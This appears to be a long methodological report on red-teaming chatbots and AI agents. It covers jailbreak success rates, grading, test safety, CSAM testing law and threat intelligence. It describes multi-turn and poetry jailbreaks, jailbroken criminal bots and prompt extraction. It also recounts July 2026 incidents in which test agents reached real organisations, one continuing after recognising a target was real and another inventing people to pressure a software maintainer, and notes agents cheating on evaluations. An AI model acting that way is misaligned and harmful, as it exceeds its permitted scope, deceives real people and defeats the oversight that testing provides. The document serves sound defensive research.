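Some tests remove safeguards to measure a model's capability. For example, OpenAI describes an evaluation for which AISI disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyberattack filters. Results from such tests do not show what an ordinary subscriber can get from the model.

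Whether the attacker gets one message or several can change the result even more than the settings do. These are some of Conley and Chang's success rates, rounded to whole numbers:

| Model | One prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
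| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

A buyer who looked only at the first column would think Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were about equally safe. The Nova result is odd, because a persistent attacker should not do worse than one who stops after a single message. This is probably because the two columns come from different sets of requests. A cleaner experiment would test each model on the same requests, with both single-message and persistent attacks.

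The success rate also depends on the unit of counting. Conley and Chang counted 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, or nearly five attacks per conversation. If an attacker fails four times in a conversation and succeeds on the fifth, the success rate is 20% by attack and 100% by conversation. The person who wants a fake review needs only one success, so the researcher counts each fresh conversation of up to five messages as one attempt.

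A tester can write the attacks herself or have software do it. Human testers notice a weak refusal and change their approach, but they are slow and get tired. Automated attackers, often language models, can keep going for as long as someone pays for the computing. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It has also found that raising the limit on computing changes how capable AI agents appear in tests, and this presumably applies to attacking agents too.

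The researcher compromises by writing 20 short scripts and having software send each one ten times, for 200 attempts. Unlike a real attacker, though, her simulated one cannot respond to what the chatbot says.

### What to compare the result with

The easiest comparison is to ask the chatbot plainly for a fake review. If it writes one for anyone who asks, it had no safeguard for the tester's scripts to bypass. Without this comparison, she might credit her phrasing for a failure that any customer could have caused.

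She can also send the scripts to the same model without the shop's instructions, and to a few rival chatbots. If only the shop's page fails, the shop's setup is probably at fault. If every chatbot fails, repairing this one will only slightly inconvenience an attacker, who can open another. The attacker may also have access to a model with no working safeguards. The Spokesman-Review describes a method for stripping the guardrails from freely available models, and the chief executive of one AI security company says the method now works from a phone.

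The remaining comparison is with a web search. Fake reviews are easy to find and copy, so the chatbot may save the attacker only a few minutes. For dangerous subjects, this comparison is a first step toward the harder task of measuring uplift, which is what a model adds to an attacker's ability beyond other available sources.

The tester should use the same grading rules for all the comparisons and run them in mixed order. If she sent the plain requests on Monday and the jailbreak scripts on Thursday, the effect of a model update on Wednesday could look like the effect of a jailbreak.

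### Records for a product that changes

A model's name and the month of the test may not be enough to identify what somebody tested, because either company can change its part of the product without notice. Another tester would need to know at least the following:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Date, time and access route of every attempt | One name can cover several versions |
| Exact version, if the product shows it | The name alone may point to the wrong model |
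| Reasoning mode, search, memory and tools | A single setting can halve the success rate |
| Account type, country and language | The company may apply different filters |
| Every message and reply, including refusals | A file of successes cannot give a rate |
| Planned number of attempts and the rule for stopping | Stopping just after a success inflates the rate |
| Grading rules and the grader's own version | A new grader can change the rate when the chatbot has not changed |

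Testers can legitimately leave the number of attempts open as long as they decide when to stop by how precise the estimate is, not by how exciting the result is. AISI offers a tool that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

If the company has withdrawn the version that was tested, good records still let someone else repeat the procedure on the current version and see whether the rate has changed. It also helps to rerun a small, fixed set of prompts every day of the test, because a sudden change in the replies suggests that the product has changed.

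Even testers with access to the developer may be unable to confirm that a fix works. After AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 in six hours, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI could not verify how well the final configuration held up because the version it received had a configuration issue.

### Deciding what counts as success

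The chatbot might agree to the request without giving a usable reply. For example, it could give advice on writing honest reviews, or produce a review too sarcastic to post. The researcher therefore decides before the test to count a reply as a success only if someone could post it unedited as a genuine customer's review. If she wrote the rule afterwards, she might be tempted to loosen it to include the most entertaining replies.

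The difference between complying with a request and giving useful help is more serious when the subject is biology. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* describes a scientist who asked Google's Deep Research for a step-by-step protocol for making a virus from a past pandemic. He received thousands of words of guidance, which he judged not fully accurate. A test that looked only for refusals would record this as a complete success for the attacker. But the errors do not prove the answer was harmless, since someone with training might spot and correct them. Graders should record whether the model complied, whether the answer was accurate, and whether it would have helped the attacker in the threat model.

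Developers dispute how much such answers help. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, developers said that many of the tests used older models and that the examples did not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm. Testers can settle the first objection by keeping a good record of the model versions they used. Judging how much the answers would help an untrained person requires knowledge of the subject, and usually some evidence about what untrained people can do.

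Experts can judge a reply's accuracy, but they may overestimate or underestimate its usefulness. A virologist may fill in a missing step without noticing that a beginner would be stuck there. She may also dismiss a written protocol because she believes the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up only by practice. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which tested three models from 2024, argues that assessments relying on this belief can create a false sense of security, because models can put much of what a project needs into words. To limit such errors, two experts can grade the replies separately without knowing which came from the jailbreak and which from the plain request.

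Few experts would want to read thousands of replies, so many testers use an automated grader, usually a language model with written rules. The grader may mistake a long, confident answer for a useful one, or flag a refusal because it repeats the request's dangerous words. It may also fail to recognize help given in a language it handles badly. Grading an agent's actions is also difficult because the agent may cheat. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a grader that checks only the final answer could credit a model with a skill it did not use.

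Cisco's May report shows how hard it can be to judge someone else's grading. Conley and Chang used the outcome labels already in their dataset and did not grade the replies again. The report does not cover the mix of human and automated review or the agreement between reviewers. They acknowledge that their rates depend on those labels and do not directly measure harm.

### Correcting the success rate

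The researcher uses an automated grader, and it marks 12 of her 200 attempts as successes, or 6%. She has already tried the grader on a separate set of replies that she and a colleague labelled by hand. It caught 90% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 4% of the failures. The share of attempts it flags should therefore be:

flagged share = 0.90 × true rate + 0.04 × (1 − true rate)

Setting the flagged share to 0.06 and solving for the true rate gives:

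true rate = (0.06 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3%

The correction is large because nearly all the attempts are failures. Even a small rate of false alarms among roughly 195 failures produces about eight wrong flags, compared with only about four correct ones. With 12 flagged replies to check, she should read them all. In a test with 12,000, she could read a random sample.

The corrected figure is still uncertain. With 200 attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval around the grader's 6% runs from about 2.7% to 9.3%, which becomes zero to about 6% after correction. The estimate is also sensitive to the grader's error rates, which she knows only from a sample. If the grader wrongly flagged 6% of failures instead of 4%, the corrected rate would be zero.

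Her imagined attacker will try 50 times. At a success rate of 2.3% per try, the chance that every try fails is 0.977^50, or about 31%, so he has about a 69% chance of getting at least one usable review. If she had used the uncorrected 6%, she would have put his chance at about 95%.

A model may still be vulnerable even if every attack in a test fails. Suppose a tester runs 100 attempts and a reliable human reader judges every reply a failure. If the true success rate were 3%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the tester cannot comfortably rule out a rate that high. At that rate, an attacker with 50 tries would succeed at least once about 78% of the time.

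These calculations assume that the tries are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success whatever happened in the others. Her test could easily break that assumption. Suppose one of her 20 scripts works 46% of the time and the other 19 never work. The average is still 2.3%. An attacker who picks one script at random and sends it 50 times has about a 5% chance of success, because he has probably picked a useless one. If he tries every script twice, he has about a 71% chance after 40 tries. She should therefore report the results for each script as well as the average.

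The assumption can fail in other ways. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better with each try, and one who finds a working script may share it. The AI company may notice the repeated requests and suspend the account, which would make later tries worthless. If the product gives nearly the same reply to the same message every time, sending it 50 times is little better than sending it once.

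Treating dependent attacks as independent also makes margins of error too narrow. Conley and Chang calculate theirs as if each multi-turn attack were a separate trial, although attacks in the same conversation share a history. They had about 466 attacks per model but only about 97 conversations, so small differences between models in the several-turns column are less certain than those margins imply. The gap between 11% and 73% is far too large for this error to explain.

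### Cisco's test of biological-weapon queries

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Cisco researchers had bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and obtained potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, the researchers gradually steered each conversation around the model's restrictions and succeeded within five turns. Amy Chang, who heads Cisco's AI threat and security research and co-wrote the May report, told the *Journal* that no model can be completely protected from a user who is persistent enough.

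Digital Trends does not say how many attempts the Cisco researchers made, so we cannot calculate a success rate. It also does not say whether they tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the public apps or a programming interface, and it mentions no expert check of the answers they obtained. Biology and terrorism experts did judge some chatbot answers "dangerously accurate", but those came from ordinary users' conversations with ChatGPT. The test is good evidence that such bypasses exist in three well-known systems, but weak evidence about how easy they are or how much they would help anyone.

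Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported an often-repeated figure, success rates of up to 88%, alongside the July test. That figure matches the top of the range in Cisco's May report, where it is the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and covers many kinds of harm. Grok was not one of the three chatbots named in July. The May success rates for multi-turn attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ranged from 11% to 25%, but they are not rates for biological-weapon queries either.

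### The poetry study

Researchers in Italy used verse and metaphor to bypass the safety controls of 31 AI systems, according to The Spokesman-Review. Some of the systems then gave help with concealing a bomb. Piercosma Bisconti, a co-founder of the AI company Dexai who worked on the study, says poetry is only one of many styles that would work.

The weakness appeared in 31 systems, so it is unlikely to come from one company's mistake. The count shows little about how often each system failed, because it could include both a system that failed on one poem in a hundred and a system that failed on every poem. The newspaper's account gives no success rates. It also omits whether the team tested finished products or bare models, who graded the answers, and whether an expert checked that the bomb advice would work.

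Researchers could measure how much the verse contributed by comparing each request with a plain-prose version. To test Bisconti's broader claim, they would also need versions in other unusual styles, such as legal jargon or a sermon, because the systems may be reacting to unfamiliar phrasing in general.

### The universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. OpenAI published the finding in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, and Penligent, a security vendor, summarises it in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*. AISI's list of blog posts includes none on Sol's safeguards, so the public account of the finding is OpenAI's description of what AISI reported.

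The tests used pre-release versions with safeguards that the jailbreaks had to defeat, so the tested models were closer to the finished product than the bare models Cisco tested in May. Penligent does not mention experts grading individual answers, but it reports that the jailbroken model could carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, and that it seemed to do as well as usual on public tests of hacking skill. These results are better evidence of useful help than a count of non-refusals, because a model can stop refusing and still give poor answers.

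AISI's finding shows that expert testers succeeded each time they tried, against safeguards that OpenAI says it tested more intensively than those of any earlier release. OpenAI also says it reproduced the attacks AISI reported and put mitigations in place, so the finding does not show that those jailbreaks work on the public version. Nor does it measure how often an ordinary user would succeed.

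## Preventing harm during the test

An adversarial test can hurt people before its results are published. The garden-shop researcher's 200 requests for fake reviews are fairly harmless as long as she posts none of the reviews. But the same chatbot can look up customers' orders, and another tester might ask a chatbot about poisons. A test can leave dangerous material where others can find it, expose strangers' data, reach systems outside the test, or distress the people who have to read the answers. Most of the precautions are easy to take if the tester chooses them before she starts.

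### Dangerous answers

If a tester checks whether a chatbot would help someone make a poison, and it does, she now has instructions for making one. One way to avoid this is to use a proxy task, a harmless task that needs the same skills as the dangerous one. For example, she could ask how to purify a peppermint extract and have a chemist grade the answer. That would give her some evidence of what the model can do, but none about its safeguards. A filter for poisons isn't designed to block a question about peppermint, so she would have to ask about the poison to test it.

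A tester can end the conversation once a reply has clearly begun to give real help, without asking for the missing steps. The start of an answer may not show whether the rest would have been accurate, so if accuracy matters, a few qualified people can continue under tighter controls. If the test is measuring a success rate, the tester can keep the planned number of attempts and limit the length of each reply instead.

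The replies will end up in more places than she expects, possibly including her browser, a cloud account that copies her screenshots, the systems of the company that runs her automated grader, and the shop's chat logs. She should keep her copies in one encrypted folder that only named people can open, and ask the shop to restrict access to its logs of the test. *The Menlo Report* (2012), a guide to the ethics of computer research whose lead authors were David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally, recommends protecting risky records for as long as they exist and destroying them after a reasonable period for checking the results. She can usually delete the dangerous part of a reply sooner and keep the grade, the settings and the refusals.

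### Other people's data

If the researcher suspects that the chatbot gives out addresses to anyone with an order number, she can prove it without a stranger's address. She and a colleague can each buy a packet of seeds, and she can try to get the colleague's address with his consent. Better still, the shop can add invented customers to its records for her to test with. If a real customer's address appears anyway, she should stop, note what happened without copying the address, and tell the shop. Trying 200 order numbers would make the finding more impressive, but it would expose up to 200 people.

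Tests with invented data can miss faults that affect only real records, such as old orders in a separate database. The shop's staff are better placed to check for those faults, since they already have access to the records.

When testing prompt injection, the tester should hide her instructions in a document that only her own account will access. If she puts them on a public web page, other people's AI assistants may read them too.

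### The people who read the answers

Somebody has to read what the test produces, which may include hundreds of threats, descriptions of torture or suicide notes. An automated grader can filter out the obvious refusals, and reviewers can view images small, blurred and without colour unless the detail matters. Rotating reviewers limits how much any one person sees but exposes more people, so it works best after other measures have reduced the reading. Staff should also be able to turn down a subject without explaining why, and to see a counsellor who knows what the work involves. A hobbyist has no employer to arrange these protections, which is a good reason to choose a less disturbing subject.

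PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the UK government planned to involve a group of experts in making such testing safe. The group's task would include protecting data, preventing leaks and looking after researchers' wellbeing. It makes sense to plan for these together, because restricting access to an image also reduces the number of people who may be upset by it.

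### Material that is illegal to create

These precautions are not enough for child sexual abuse material. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce or possess such material, including computer-generated images that viewers could not tell from photographs of a real child, and has no general exception for safety research. Longpre and colleagues call these "strict-liability cases", which is a little loose because a prosecutor still has to prove that the person knew what she had. But a good reason for having the material is no defence. The main possession statute, section 2252A of the federal criminal code, gives a limited defence to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement. That defence may help a person who comes across an image by accident, but neither it nor a company's safe harbour protects someone who sets out to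 make one.

An outside tester therefore cannot safely ask an image generator for this material to see whether it refuses. She may commit a serious crime if the safeguard fails, and a refusal shows only that it worked once. She also cannot measure a success rate, confirm that a repair has worked, or keep the evidence. A developer can disconnect the image generator and test only the filter on incoming requests, so that a failure produces a log entry but no image. However, this does not show what the generator would do with a request that got through.

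Even reporting such a failure is risky, because attaching the image to a report would distribute it. Child-safety experts raised this danger with Longpre and colleagues, who found that only one of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws gave guidance on such material. Someone who comes across it unexpectedly should stop, take no screenshots, send it to nobody, and contact the police or the national hotline.

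British law created the same problem. The Home Office acknowledged in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested whether an AI system could produce this material, so they could not find out when safeguards failed. Meanwhile, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, saw reports of AI-generated abuse material rise from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025, according to the government announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

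Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* let the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. These include making and possessing indecent images of children, as well as offences involving extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. The defence applies to testing whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether someone has made or adapted it to do so. The government's announcement named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

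These sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but they do not themselves authorise anyone to test. Ministers must first make the regulations, with Parliament's approval, and then authorise the particular tester. The authorisation can carry conditions, and the regulations can make breaking them an offence punishable by a fine. The minister can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Until a tester has seen both the regulations and her own authorisation, she should assume the ordinary law applies. Under that law, creating or possessing abuse images, including AI-generated ones, "is already illegal", according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

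The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model adapted to produce abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. Once it is, a researcher who downloads such a model to study it could break the law even if she generates no images, unless she is authorised or another defence applies. British authorisation would presumably not protect her from prosecution in the United States, which matters to a company with staff or servers in both countries.

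### Tests that reached real organisations

An AI agent can use tools and act over many steps, whereas a chatbot that only writes text can do little outside the conversation. Testers therefore normally run agents in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other computers. For the garden shop, the sandbox would be a copy of the site with invented customers and no way to send email or issue refunds. In July 2026, three organisations found that tests of agents had reached real systems.

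On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of those runs had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside firm, had provided the test environment. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

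The UK's AISI also had an incident that month, which its *Incident Report* describes. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

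| Test | Who was affected | How the model responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | A company whose name matched the fictional target's; the model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and continued |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran its malicious software, one of them a security company's, whose credentials it took | Considered the possibility early on, then decided it was in a simulation |
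| Anthropic, internal research model | One company, after the model had scanned about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the company was real, and stopped |
| AISI, mostly Claude Mythos 5 | The maintainer, other GitHub users and people who received malicious files or messages | AISI cannot yet establish what the agents believed |

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months to discover them.

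AISI contained its incident much faster. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the activity started, and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI contacted the affected parties, including GitHub, which helped it remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

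Anthropic plans to monitor test transcripts continuously and check its outside testing firms more rigorously. AISI is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. A faulty prompt had led some agents to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its scope, though others misbehaved with correct instructions. Both organisations were also discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI systems. That would be useful because nearly everything known about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible for them. Anthropic, for example, considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models' values, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

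Comparisons between the models also require caution. At AISI, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included an out-of-scope action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and messages on GitHub that later agents found and used. This may account for part of the difference. Anthropic likewise cautions against reading much into its newest model being the one that stopped, since it did not compare the three models under the same conditions.

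### Judging the AISI case by the Menlo Report

*The Menlo Report*, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapted the Belmont Report of 1979, a guide to ethics in medical and behavioural research. It kept Belmont's three principles and added a fourth. It argues that researchers should ask whether their work could harm people, including people they never meant to study, such as the maintainer in the AISI case. Researchers had often assumed that a study of computers involved no human subjects.

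Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part in research, and it extends to those who are "not targets of research yet are impacted". The maintainer had no chance to refuse, and the agent deceived them about who was asking. Under the American rules the report discusses, an ethics board can waive consent only if the research involves no more than minimal risk. Those rules may not bind a British institute, but they are a useful standard. It is hard to call the risk minimal when an agent has a hacking task, open internet access and no filters. AISI later told the people affected, as the report recommends when researchers could not ask first. Going through GitHub also fits the report's advice to notify a service provider that can reach people the researchers cannot.

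Beneficence requires researchers to assess the likely harms and benefits systematically and to prepare for the worst plausible outcome. AISI did this assessment poorly. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also relied on general security monitoring instead of watching the test as it ran. Once alerted, it responded well, but by then the agents had been contacting strangers for days.

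Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. Everyone may benefit from knowing what these models can do, but the burden fell on a few people who use public software or maintain it, often without pay. AISI let the agent choose them, so although AISI did not select them unfairly, nobody there considered whether they should bear the risk.

Under the added principle, respect for law and public interest, researchers should check the law, be open about their methods and answer for what they do. AISI had the developers' agreement to switch off their filters, but the developers could not give permission for anything on GitHub, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms. AISI did much better on openness. It published an account that included its own mistakes, along with a longer technical report.

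### Whether precautions make tests less realistic

Testers have a serious reason to resist some of these precautions. AISI allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and switched off the filters to find out the most the models could do. This produced a valuable finding that a test on a sealed network might have missed. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called the Mythos 5 episode its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

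That is a strong argument for studying such behaviour, but a weaker one for leaving the internet open. AISI gave its agents access so that they could download tools, and a list of approved sites would have been enough for that. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. To learn whether an agent would deceive a maintainer, AISI could set up a private copy of a code-hosting site and have colleagues play the maintainers. The agent might realise that the site was fake and behave differently, but using the real internet does not remove that difficulty, because AISI could not tell what its agents believed there either.

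Some precautions also make a test more realistic. Anthropic's models mistook real companies for part of the exercise partly because their instructions wrongly stated that they had no internet access. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have kept its model off the internet. Human security testers get the same information in their rules of engagement. Live monitoring barely reduces realism, at least until someone intervenes, and by the time an agent writes to a stranger, the tester has usually learned what she set out to learn.

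*The Menlo Report* does not expect researchers to remove every risk, on the grounds that this would discourage useful work. Its example is a researcher who runs live malicious software on his own computers to study the criminals controlling it. Even with several layers of protection, the software might infect someone else's machine. The report weighs that risk against the benefit of understanding the software and against the infections that people already face every day. An agent test could be justified in the same way, but the tester would have to repeat the comparison for each new model, because a newer agent may be able to escape a sandbox that was adequate for an older one.

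AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. A good justification would name the question that testers cannot answer on a closed network and the person who will watch the test and have the authority to cut the connection.

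## Turning test results into threat intelligence

The garden-shop researcher's best estimate is that the chatbot writes a usable fake review in 2.3% of hostile attempts. The shop's owner wants to know whether to expect fake reviews. The estimate isn't enough to answer that, because it only measures what a hostile customer could get. A threat also requires someone who wants the reviews, can reach the chatbot and knows how to use what it writes.

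### Five questions about a finding

A tester should start by checking whether the model's output works outside the test. A review site might delete a fake review within the hour. Malicious code that looks right to a grader may not run, and a laboratory protocol may fail at a step nobody checked. Testers can often check this safely, for example by asking the review site's staff whether their filters would catch the text.

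Then she can ask about uplift. The cleanest way to measure it is to give two similar groups the same task, let both use the internet, and let only one use the model:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

If 36 of 100 beginners finish a task with the model and 30 of 100 finish it without the model, the uplift is six percentage points. Uplift can also be time or money saved. If 2.3% of tries succeed, an attacker would need about 43 tries on average for each review, and he could write one himself in less time. But if all the successes came from one script that works 46% of the time, someone with that script would need only about two tries per review and could produce hundreds in an evening.

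The next step is to describe who would want the output, such as a rival shop or a business that sells reviews by the hundred. The review seller has the stronger motive but probably gains less, since it already has working tools. Access to a public chatbot is easy to judge, but skill is harder to judge because a person who can get a dangerous answer may be unable to act on it.

She should also check the provider's logs, reports from victims, and forums where criminals trade to find out whether anyone has been seen doing it. Finding no cases is stronger evidence when the act would be common and easy to notice. If the shop has checked its reviews for a year and found no suspicious ones, that is decent evidence. For a rare attack that could kill many people, the absence of past cases provides little reassurance.

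Finally, she has to state how confident she is, which is separate from how likely the event is. Someone who has examined a coin can say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give one of them a 50% chance of winning, but with low confidence. Confidence should rise with independent evidence, so five newspapers repeating one company's blog post count as one source.

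Asking the questions in this order saves work, because testers rarely need to study the likely users of output that fails in practice. But a confirmed case can overturn the earlier answers. If criminals keep paying for something a tester thought useless, she probably misjudged it.

### Chatbots sold to criminals

Research on criminal products starts with people whose intent is fairly clear. The best known is WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards that appeared on an underground forum in June 2023 and generally cost €60 to €100 a month. Its seller built it on GPT-J, a freely available model from 2021. The service closed in August 2023, on the day a journalist identified the man behind it, but other sellers adopted the name.

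In *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, Simonovich (2025), of the network-security company Cato Networks, investigated whether the newer sellers had trained their own models. He gained access to two bots on the messaging app Telegram, which sellers had advertised in October 2024 and February 2025 on BreachForums, another underground forum. He asked each bot who it was, then requested a phishing email and a script to collect passwords from a Windows computer, and both complied. He then used jailbreak techniques to learn which model each bot ran on and what hidden instructions its seller had given it.

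The February bot said it ran on Grok, xAI's commercial model. Its hidden instructions were to play a criminal character and bypass Grok's safeguards. When Simonovich tried again a few days later, the seller had changed the instructions and forbidden the bot to reveal them. The October bot was instructed not to answer as the standard Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, and it gave two technical details that match Mixtral's design. Simonovich concluded that both sellers had adapted existing models.

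The hidden instructions are the best evidence, because a seller has little reason to mention Mixtral in them unless he is using it. Simonovich considered whether the line could be a leftover or a decoy, and thought the technical details made that less likely. Those details are weaker support than they seem, because a language model can't inspect its own design, and its description may come from its training data or the seller's instructions. Mixtral's specifications are also public, and other models share some of them. Simonovich expresses "high confidence" in the Mixtral link but states the Grok link as fact, on somewhat less evidence. His report includes no confirmation from either company, although xAI could have searched its logs for the leaked instructions.

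Identifying the model helps because it shows who can act. xAI can look for the February seller's account and close it. Anyone can download Mixtral, so if the October bot's seller runs his own copy, Mistral has no account to close, and defenders should expect that bot or something like it to survive.

Simonovich has less evidence about harm. He doesn't report running the script or comparing the bots' answers with what an ordinary user could get from Grok or Mixtral, so the uplift is unknown. The October seller's Telegram channel had about 7,500 members, but many may never have bought access, and some buyers may never have attacked anyone. Simonovich doesn't say whether Cato paid for access. A tester who subscribes to such a service may be funding a criminal, and she should decide beforehand, preferably with a lawyer, whether what she could learn justifies that risk.

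### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security software company CrowdStrike, describes a weakness that appears without any attacker. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that anyone can download. It gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied a line of background about who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It tried 121 versions of this line with every task and sent each combination five times, for 30,250 requests per model. The background was irrelevant to the tasks, so it should not have affected the code's security.

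Another language model graded the code. R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added background, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the task.

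CrowdStrike summarised the effect as an increase of "up to 50%". In its Tibet example, the rate of insecure code rose by 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline. A reader who saw only the 50% figure could think that half of the code was insecure. VentureBeat repeated the figure and wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance", although CrowdStrike had called it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggested that training to follow the Communist Party's values might have accidentally taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, but said it lacked the information to establish the cause.

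The Tibet result is weak evidence by itself. Each background line produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers and all the answers are independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. With 120 backgrounds, we would expect three or four such gaps by chance. The pattern across backgrounds is more persuasive, because the worse results were concentrated on subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive. CrowdStrike says that several differences were statistically significant, but it doesn't say which test it used or whether it allowed for the number of comparisons.

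The automated grader is a smaller worry. It agreed with a human on 91% of 85 answers, and random mistakes would tend to hide a difference between backgrounds rather than create one. But a grader that was harsher on code mentioning Tibet could create one, and 85 answers spread over 121 backgrounds are too few to rule that out.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community group. Every version had severe flaws, and in the one CrowdStrike describes in detail, anyone could open the administrator's page. Versions for a football fan club had less serious flaws. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many attempts it made at either site, so this is best read as an illustration.

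For a defender, the finding describes a flaw in a tool, and the threat is still hypothetical. Hackers who spy on Tibetan or Uyghur organisations might want to exploit the flaw, but they would need a target that writes its software with R1 and names itself in the model's instructions. Even then, most of the risk would come from the 19% of programs that are vulnerable even without that identifying detail. CrowdStrike reports no such attack. These organisations can still take the simple precaution of leaving their identity out of the instructions and having a person check the code.

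CrowdStrike tested the downloaded R1 model directly, without any filters that DeepSeek may add to its app, so the result applies best to organisations that run R1 themselves. CrowdStrike also found similar effects in a smaller version of R1, but the study can't show whether DeepSeek's later models behave the same way.

### Planted claims in chatbot answers

People who run influence operations plant false claims online, and a chatbot that searches the web may repeat them to someone who asks an innocent question. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, audits how often this happens. It takes the claims from its own catalogue (Axios, *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, 2025). In August 2025 it tested ten chatbots on ten of these claims. It used three styles of prompt: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to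 get past safeguards (Dataconomy, 2025).

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gives the first two rows of this table, and the third is what remains:

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 0% |
| Answered without repeating it | 51% | 65% |

False answers nearly doubled, as the title says, but sound answers also increased because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. NewsGuard links this change to their new ability to search the web. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard's comparison is more useful for tracking the total amount of misinformation, and the share among answered questions is more useful for deciding whether to trust an answer.

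The scores for individual chatbots are less reliable than the overall rate because each chatbot received only 30 prompts. The Decoder reported that Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time and Gemini 16.67%. These rates represent three and five answers, so a difference of two answers determined the ranking of the two best performers.

The overall rate also combines two threats. The neutral questions measure the risk to the victim, an ordinary reader, while the requests designed to get past safeguards measure how useful the chatbot would be to the attacker, a propagandist. A defender can't tell from a single percentage which problem is worse.

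In January 2026 the rate was just over 28% across 11 chatbots, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The fall from 35% may reflect better chatbots, easier claims or the different set of chatbots. NewsGuard's page for its next audit, run in May, gives no rate and offers the full report to readers who fill in a contact form.

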